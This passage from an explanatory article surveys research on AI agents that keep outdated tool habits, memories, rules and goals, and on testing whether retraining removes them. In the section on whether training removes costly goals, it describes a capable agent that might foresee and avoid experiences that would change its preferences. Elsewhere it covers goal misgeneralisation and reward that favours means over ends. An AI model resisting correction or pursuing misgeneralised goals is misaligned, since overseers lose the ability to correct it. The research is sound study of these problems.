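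Read-back was the only remedy in the comparison that worked well with incomplete documentation, because the stored result shows what the service did even if no manual explains it. Agents still used the old field or value first, then saw the error and corrected it. This took more than twice as many calls as a task with valid experience, and more than three times as many when the documentation was incomplete. Read-back also works only if the agent can undo its first action, which is easy for a cancelled meeting but not for an email sent to the wrong people.

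If the service returns the stored record automatically, the agent doesn't have to decide to look. But in 59 of the 77 failures that remained, the agent received a record containing the error and did nothing.

The services were small and artificial, the tasks were short, and each change affected a single detail. Xu and colleagues used one simple harness, so agents with built-in planning or checking steps may do better.

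### Why a history written by researchers can hide the problem

In many studies of agent memory, researchers write the history the agent is given. This saves time and ensures that every agent starts from the same text. But agents copy procedures as well as individual calls from a history, so the researchers' good habits can affect the result.

Xu and colleagues replaced the record of the agent's own earlier task with a scripted one in which the agent made the correct call, read back the result and confirmed it. In runs with out-of-date experience, agents given the scripted record read back their own entries 84% of the time, compared with 30% for agents given their own history. Their success rate was 88%, compared with 46%. The change that made the experience out of date appeared to lower success by 11 percentage points with the scripted record, about a fifth of the 54 points lost with the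 agents' own history.

When the researchers removed the read-back from the written history, agents read back in only 17% of runs and succeeded in 58%. That success rate is still higher than with their own history, so the checking step doesn't explain the whole difference. To predict how an agent will behave once deployed, a tester should have it do the earlier tasks itself, with the tools and harness it will use in deployment.

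### Rules that return after someone deletes them

The experience in these tests was correct when the agent acquired it, but memory can also preserve a rule that was mistaken from the start. Deleting such a rule may not get rid of it permanently. Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen writes itself a rule to search every cupboard before it uses the microwave. The search is pointless, but the agent does it in its next ten tasks, and most of them succeed. If someone then deletes the rule, the agent's records still contain ten runs that begin with a search of the cupboards, and the agent may write the same rule again when it next looks through them for lessons.

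Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. It needs three things to happen, and they express its probability for one new rule as

q × α × η

Let q be the probability that the agent draws on runs in which a faulty rule was present, α the probability that the new rule is then faulty as well, and η the probability that the agent stores it. The probability that the agent stores a new faulty rule in this way is the product qαη. If the three values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, the product is 0.14. Removing the affected runs from memory lowers q, and a stricter check on new rules lowers η. Deleting only the old rule does not directly change q or η.

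Their alternative, *Anti-Persistence*, keeps records of what happened but no general rules. Before each task, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks and uses them in one of four ways. It can read them directly, extract useful actions from the successes, form a plan from the successes, or derive warnings from the failures. It discards the resulting guidance after the task. To choose among the four, it scores each one:

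score = average past reward on similar tasks + c × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of past attempts the agent compares, n is the number that used this method, and c sets the weight of exploration. Methods the agent has rarely tried therefore get a bonus. The average gives more weight to closer and more recent tasks, and each extra model call to write guidance slightly reduces the reward.

Wang and colleagues tested the design with three models on household tasks, online shopping and school science. After ten rounds of learning, Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9% of new tasks on average. Agents that stored only records succeeded on 53.5%, those that stored only rules on 49.0%, and those that stored both on 49.3%. In a more direct comparison, all agents generated guidance in the same way, but some discarded it and others kept it for later tasks.

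| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

### How far the evidence is causal

The comparison in the table is good evidence that keeping the guidance lowered success in these settings. It doesn't show that errors were reproducing, because an agent that keeps a bad rule could also do worse by continuing to use that rule directly.

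Wang and colleagues looked for signs that faulty rules produce more faulty rules by tracing which stored rules had been present in the runs behind each new rule. They flagged a rule as faulty if agents did at least five percentage points worse on tasks where they retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, new rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points. But agents may tend to retrieve certain rules on harder tasks, which could get both an old rule and its descendants flagged even if none of them were wrong. Wang and colleagues also lacked the group sizes and a usable measure of uncertainty, and they present the result only as an association.

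Another experiment tested whether wrong rules do immediate harm. On 30 tasks in simulated apps, an agent succeeded on 23% without any rules, 40% with useful rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The useful rules clearly helped, while the wrong ones led to only one fewer success than having no rules.

For a more direct test, a tester could plant a wrong rule in one of two identical copies of an agent. After both copies have worked for a while, the tester deletes the rule and asks each copy to draw lessons from its own record. If the copy that had the rule then makes the error more often than the other, its record must be the source. Wang and colleagues did not run this test.

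Checking rules before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 filtered new rules for the shopping task, the success rate of an agent that relied on stored rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the rules that passed the filter to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

It is also unclear whether discarding rules would help after a silent change, because the environments in these tests stayed the same. Anti-Persistence keeps the raw records, which would include every outdated tool call. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, agents' performance fell most when the full earlier conversation was in the context. A design that protects an agent against its own bad generalisations could therefore leave it exposed to outdated records.

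### Recognising that a stored fact has expired

New information can also make a memory wrong without mentioning it. In an example from the STALE benchmark by Chao and colleagues, a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day, and months later asks for advice about a broken leg. The assistant should then stop assuming that the user cycles. The benchmark tests this with three kinds of prompt: a direct question about whether the user still cycles, a request for a bicycle maintenance plan that assumes the user still rides every day, and a request for a commuting plan that mentions neither the cycling nor the broken leg.

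Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model Chao and colleagues tested, averaged 55.2%, but its results varied widely by question type.

| Question | New information about the same fact | New information about something related |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about the old fact | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes that the old fact is still true | 30% | 14% |
| Needs the current fact without mentioning it | 71% | 55% |

The first column of results covers cases such as a user from Seattle who mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland, and the second covers cases such as the broken leg. A tester who asks only the direct question would greatly overestimate how well the model uses the information it has.

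In the memory system LightMem, much of the trouble began when new information came in. The corresponding old entry was among the system's closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating. Both versions stayed in memory, and the model had to choose between them later. In two Qwen models, attention to the newer conversation was relatively higher when the model answered the third type of question correctly, though this is only a correlation, as with conversational inertia.

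Chao and colleagues therefore built CUPMEM, which checks related memories as soon as new information arrives and marks each as valid, in need of replacement, or uncertain. It also searches for memories that the new information affects only indirectly. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, CUPMEM raised the average from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came on the first two types of question. On the third it reached only 32% and 43%, less than Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved without CUPMEM. *PACMI* also passes changes on to dependent memories, and it keeps invalid ones as a historical record, since they may still be right about the past.

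### Choosing which memories to check

An agent with many memories can't check the source of every one before each decision. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested which ones agents choose to check. In the main scenario, an agent inherits six short memories about a business and may look up the sources of two. One memory records that a targeted discount drove customers away and includes a rule against using it again. A newer record withdraws the rule, but the memory still contains it. A competitor then cuts its prices, which makes the discount tempting.

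Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI looked up the source of a withdrawn prohibition in only about 20% of runs, compared with 67% when the same memory contained no prohibition. As a result, they followed the prohibition in 116 of 150 runs. Whenever they did look up the source, they acted on the newer record. When the experimenter reassigned one of the two checks to this source, decisions that matched the newer record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, so the agents could use the correction but had usually checked other sources instead. Ten further models showed the same pattern.

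A larger budget changed this. The next table compares how often agents checked the critical source with how often they would have checked it by picking at random.

| Checks allowed, out of six memories | Agents checked the critical source | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 33% |
| 3 | 42% | 50% |
| 4 | 89% | 67% |

Showing agents the date of the latest record for each memory didn't noticeably change what they checked. Their checks did shift when one added sentence told them to prefer memories that state a limit on one of their options. In a version with three such memories, that sentence raised the number of correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150.

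Leaving a prohibition unchecked isn't necessarily a bad policy, because if prohibitions rarely expire, an agent may learn more by checking something else. The experiment doesn't show how often they expire in practice. The successful instruction was also tested under favourable conditions, since the expired limit applied to the option that the situation made attractive. An agent with hundreds of memories, many of which state valid limits, could follow the same instruction and use up its checks before reaching the expired one.

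## Checking whether retraining has removed an old rule

A developer can delete a bad note or shorten a conversation, but changing a rule in an agent's weights usually takes more training. Even if a retrained agent passes every test of the new rule, the old rule may still be in its weights and return in another setting. If the agent fails the tests, its training may have given it too little experience of better alternatives.

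### When an agent rarely tries the better action

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns about an action mainly by taking it. Suppose it chooses between an old action and a better one. Let p be the probability that it chooses the better action, Δ the extra reward from doing so, and η the step size. A *policy-gradient* method changes the policy in whatever direction raises the expected reward. Here it adjusts the *logit* of p, which is ln(p/(1 − p)), and the average update raises the logit by

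ηΔp(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is 0.25ηΔ, but at p = 0.001 it is about 250 times smaller. Adding up many small updates, the number the agent needs to reach p = 0.5 is about

[1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)] / (ηΔ)

| Starting probability of the better action | Updates to reach 50% | Updates if ηΔ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13/(ηΔ) | 133 |
| 1% | 108/(ηΔ) | 1,082 |
| 0.1% | 1,013/(ηΔ) | 10,128 |

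The agent always comes to prefer the better action eventually, but the time this takes grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability it gives that action at the start. An agent that starts at 0.1% reaches only 0.2% halfway through the updates and about 1% after nine tenths of them. A team that checks halfway could easily conclude that the training has no effect.

*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) calls this condition *sub-optimal policy saturation* and notes that noise in the rewards doesn't help the agent escape, because the updates barely vary either. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) similarly proves that when a language model can succeed, fall back on a safe answer or make an error, the policy gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of any one of these outcomes approaches 1. In related work, *The Reasoning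 Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems mostly improved a model's performance on problems it could solve at the start.

Training the agent to imitate demonstrations of the better action avoids the delay. Each update raises that action's logit by η(1 − p), which is largest when its probability p is small, so increasing p from 0.1% to 50% takes only about 8/η updates.

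*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can get permanently stuck on an old rule. The researchers reversed the order of an agent's actions about ten times during training, without telling it. In a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill to reach a flag, PPO learned only the first ordering. The agent gets no useful signal until the car reaches the flag, so an agent that never gets there can't learn. An evolution strategy, which tries small random changes to one network, also kept to the first ordering, because all its variants scored about equally badly after a reversal. Only a genetic algorithm, which keeps a varied population of networks, fully learned both orderings. But its performance fell to that of an untrained agent after each switch, so it had to relearn every time.

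### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Even plenty of good data may not help if the network has lost *plasticity*, the ability to learn from new data. A related problem is *primacy bias*, in which an agent relies too heavily on its earliest experience.

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed this with a simulated four-legged robot. They collected 100 data points, updated the agent 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million further steps, the agent had still not recovered. In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly, but a new agent that started with that agent's data soon came close to the best possible performance.

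That second experiment suggests training a fresh network on the stuck agent's data as a diagnostic test. If the fresh network learns well, the fault is probably in the old network. If it also fails, the data may lack examples of the better action, as in the two-action calculation.

Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of the network while keeping the stored data. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised one algorithm's average score from 501 to 656. Deleting the stored data as well badly hurt performance. But if the stored data predate a change in the environment, a reset network could relearn the outdated rule from them.

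Plasticity can also decline slowly. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of picture apart. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a simple linear model, or worse. In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot trained with PPO had to adapt its walk whenever the floor's friction changed. It did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Its performance also collapsed when the friction stayed constant, so the decline doesn't require a changing environment. Penalizing large weights reduced the problem, as did regularly resetting a few little-used units.

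Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, found the same kind of decline in language models. They trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, and regularly tested how fast a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. The smallest models started to get worse after the first round of languages, while one with 83 million parameters improved until the seventh. The effects were fairly small. They estimate from the trend that a model with a billion parameters would start to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8 but doesn't prevent it.

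Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents in simulated control tasks lost most of their plasticity early in training, rather than slowly throughout it. In the hardest noisy tasks, unstable value estimates did more damage than a gradual loss of plasticity. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports that language models become hard to improve by reinforcement learning if developers first train them too long on worked examples.

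*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) points out that ordinary tests measure only what a model does now, and that the next round of training may change one model far more than another. A team that plans to correct an agent later should therefore measure how fast a copy of it learns something new.

### Old goals after a second round of training

Retraining can teach an agent a new goal and still leave an earlier preference in place. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents learned one goal, and another 96 learned one goal and then a second. They then tested each of the 108 agents in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first across 100 episodes.

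The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which one an agent preferred in about 90% of the comparisons that Brown and Young had held back. Preferences from the first stage of training also lasted. An agent that learned to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

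If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and left the preference for the new feature weak. Brown and Young explain this with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. The model describes an agent with ten numbers, which is also the total number of colours and shapes in the tests. Each training stage raises the value of its goal object until it reaches a target. The increase at each step again contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of going to the goal.

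As a simplified case, suppose an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, all features are equally easy to learn, and the target is 1.

| Training history | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second row, red already contributes half of the target, so the agent has less to learn about crosses. If it later chooses between a blue diamond and a blue cross, it will tend to go to the diamond, even though it trained most recently on crosses. In the real agents, shapes generally influenced choices more than colours did, and crosses had the most influence.

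Brown and Young fitted the model to 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second object in the maze that gave no reward. The model identified the preferred object in 88% of clear cases, compared with 77% for a version that used only the last stage of training. Even when fitted only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of two-stage agents better than the last-stage version did. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so most of the model's success comes from information about which goals an agent has had, and much less from their order.

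These preferences don't show that the agents resisted correction. In the 96 basic two-stage histories, the maze contained only the current goal during training, so the agent never lost reward by going to a diamond in the second stage and had no evidence against its old preference. A team that wants to remove an old goal should include it in the new training environment and make pursuing it unrewarding. The experiments also used only one kind of network, one learning algorithm and a single training run for each agent.

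### Old responses that return in animals

Animal researchers have studied the return of old behaviour for decades. In *extinction*, a response that used to bring a reward no longer does, and the animal gradually stops making it. For the model-free rat with its stored values, extinction is unlearning. Fifty unrewarded presses would lower the lever's value from 0.96 to about 0.005, and only new rewards could raise it again.

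In real animals, by contrast, extinction leaves at least part of the original learning intact, according to a wide consensus described in *The computational nature of memory modification*. One explanation is that the animal forms a second memory that competes with the first. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) describes two ways an extinguished action can come back, and researchers know of at least two more. The last column of the table suggests a similar test for a program.

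| Effect | What brings the old response back | Similar test for a program |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous recovery | Time away from extinction | Test again after other work or training |
| Renewal | A return to the original setting | Restore the old interface or prompt |
| Reinstatement | The old reward arriving by itself | Provide the old reward without the old action |
| Resurgence | A worse payoff for the replacement response | Make the new method fail |

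The first comparison is the loosest, because a program's weights don't change while it is switched off. A delay is useful only if something during it could change the program's weights or context.

According to *Minding the Gap*, learned responses carry over readily to new settings, but extinction tends to hold only in the setting where it took place. A tester who checks an agent only in its retraining environment would therefore be looking where the old rule is least likely to reappear.

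The old response can return in some detail. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* describes an experiment in which rats learned to press the middle lever of seven. The researchers then stopped rewarding presses and rewarded the rats for pulling a chain instead. When they stopped rewarding chain pulls too, the rats pressed the levers again, mostly around the middle as before. Random searching would have spread the presses more evenly.

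Extinction may offer little protection against relapse once the reward itself returns. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* reviews a study in which rats could again earn alcohol by responding. Rats that had gone through extinction responded less at first than rats that hadn't, but about as much in total.

### What fine-tuning removes from a language model

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning erases earlier behaviour or only masks it. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each symbol could be written in six equivalent ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three of them.

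The share of the other three forms in the models' output soon fell from half to almost zero. But when the earlier part of a text contained those forms, the models still predicted what came next almost as well as the best possible predictor. This ability declined only after fine-tuning had continued for orders of magnitude longer.

The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate, η. The time until the models stopped writing the old forms was proportional to 1/η, while the time until they lost the ability to read them was proportional to 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a third therefore makes the first change take three times as long and the second nine times. This fits the researchers' explanation that a steady push from the training data suppresses the behaviour, while random noise in the updates slowly wears away the knowledge behind it. Training for longer is a poor way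 to remove an old rule because the noise isn't aimed at that rule and could wear away other unused knowledge too.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that had learned English and French. When they fine-tuned it on English alone, it stopped producing French long before the hundredth step. If they put French back into the training data at that point, the model recovered immediately, but it relearned French far less well once its internal representation of the language had started to decay.

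The evidence for larger models is more limited. In two code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers saw a similar separation only in some cases. They studied only training on examples, so reinforcement learning may behave differently. Their main experiments removed old forms without teaching a replacement, but a team correcting an outdated rule usually wants the agent to do something else.

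### A procedure for testing a retrained agent

The findings suggest a procedure, although nobody has yet tested it as a whole. Suppose a team has retrained a coding agent to use a new test command because the old one no longer runs any tests. The team needs two comparison agents: a copy from before the retraining, and one that learned only the new command. It then proceeds as follows:

1. **Test in the new setting.** The agent works on projects like those in its retraining. A failure here means that the retraining hasn't worked, perhaps because the agent hardly ever tried the new command.
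2. **Test in the old setting.** The projects have the file names and instructions that used to go with the old command, but the command still doesn't work. If it did, using it would be correct.
3. **Test in mixed settings.** Old and new cues appear together, as the two objects did in the maze tests.
4. **Test after a delay.** The agent first does other work, or goes through its next round of training on something else.
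5. **Make the new command fail.** If the retrained agent goes back to the old command more often than the agent that never learned it, some of the old rule remains.
6. **Retrain a copy briefly on the old task.** The team measures how many examples it needs to learn the old command again, then discards the copy.

Rare relapses are easy to miss. If the old command has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each trial, it has a 74% chance of never appearing in 300 trials. After 300 trials without a relapse, the team can be 95% confident only that the relapse rate is below about 1%. If the agent's action probabilities are available, comparing them before and after retraining is more sensitive than counting errors.

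The last step needs a control, because an agent may relearn slowly for reasons unrelated to the old rule. In *Stagnant Neuron* (2026), teams of game-playing agents learned much more slowly even when they returned to a scenario they had seen before. The team running the check should therefore also teach another copy of the agent an unfamiliar command of similar difficulty.

| Relearning the old command | Learning an unfamiliar command | Likely explanation |
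|---|---|---|
| Fast | Slow | Retraining masked the old rule |
| Fast | Fast | The agent learns quickly, so the test is inconclusive |
| Slow | Fast | Little of the old rule remains |
| Slow | Slow | The agent may have lost plasticity, so the test is inconclusive |

If the agent that learned only the new command learns the old one just as fast as the retrained agent, the retrained agent's speed may come from what the two commands have in common. The team should teach the old command with demonstrations, because an agent that learns from reward alone and almost never tries the old command would seem to have forgotten it.

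A masked rule can be useful if the old command might become correct again, because the agent can recover it quickly. It is a bigger concern if the old behaviour is dangerous, or if somebody else can fine-tune the model later.

### Does training remove goals that cost reward?

AI safety researchers disagree about what happens to an unwanted goal during long training. One example is the delivery robot that still fetches a key card it no longer needs, if we assume that faster deliveries earn more reward.

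Some researchers expect training to remove the habit. The robot's trips to the desk vary a little in length, and the shorter ones lead to faster deliveries. Training strengthens whatever the robot did on those deliveries, so the detour should shrink until it disappears. On this view, a habit lasts only if it doesn't reduce reward or if training ends too soon.

Others reply that the robot learns only from the deliveries it makes, and its early habit determines which ones it tries, which helps the habit persist. A more capable agent might even foresee that an experience would change its preferences, and avoid it. The first group objects that such an agent would also foresee the extra reward and go after it. But an agent can predict a reward without wanting it, and may still choose according to the preferences it learned earlier.

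The two-action calculation shows that retraining takes far longer when an agent rarely varies its behaviour. With ηΔ = 0.1, a robot that skips the desk on one delivery in ten needs 133 updates to reach an even chance of skipping it. A robot that skips it on one delivery in a million needs about ten million updates. Both sides could therefore be right about different agents. This explanation fits the reversed-action experiment, in which the varied population found the new ordering and PPO didn't, although PPO had probably also lost plasticity.

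Neither argument implies that training will remove a goal that doesn't reduce the agent's reward during training. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. They still played competently but pursued the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. Running to the right had worked throughout training, so more training on the same levels would have given them no reason to stop. Singh and colleagues address this weakness by training agents in altered software environments where the usual assumptions are false.

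### When the training reward favours the means

So far, the reward has been correct and the agent has failed to follow it. But an agent can also pursue an outdated means because its training still rewards it for doing so. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse this case with three states:

- a common state with a reward of 0, which takes a long time to leave;
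- a means, which costs 1 point per step and gives access to the goal;
- the goal, which gives a large reward M and then returns the agent to the common state.

In the means state, the agent can stay or move on to the goal. Suppose M is 100 and the agent leaves the common state with probability 0.01 per step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99 points, or 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do.

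Now suppose the designers want to encourage progress and give the means a reward of 5 instead of −1. An agent that stays there forever collects 5 points per step, while one that completes the cycle averages (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03. The agent therefore stays and, by the true reward, loses 1 point on every step, which is the worst possible result. Any reward above 0.99 for the means would have had the same effect, even though the goal is worth 100.

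The problem arises when the agent can't return often to the valuable goal but can easily remain in a state that leads to it. It can also arise when nobody intends to reward the means. Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices between two courses of action. People choose partly based on what an action will lead to, but the usual method treats every choice as evidence of immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, with unlimited data, the learned reward for a state equals its long-term value plus a constant, so the means gets a high reward because it is useful for reaching the goal.

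An agent trained with a learned reward on the video game Montezuma's Revenge had to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed, and the agent stayed on the top rung instead of continuing to the key. The proof doesn't apply directly to more complex environments like this one, but the behaviour follows the same pattern.

More training won't correct this fault, because the agent is already doing what its training rewards. The robot with the useless key card could have the same fault if its designers once gave it points for picking up the card and never removed them. To find out, they can compare the total training reward for a delivery with the card and one without. If the delivery with the card earns more, they need to correct the reward before they retrain the robot. If it earns less, the robot has kept an old habit, and they can start by making it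 deliver without the card.
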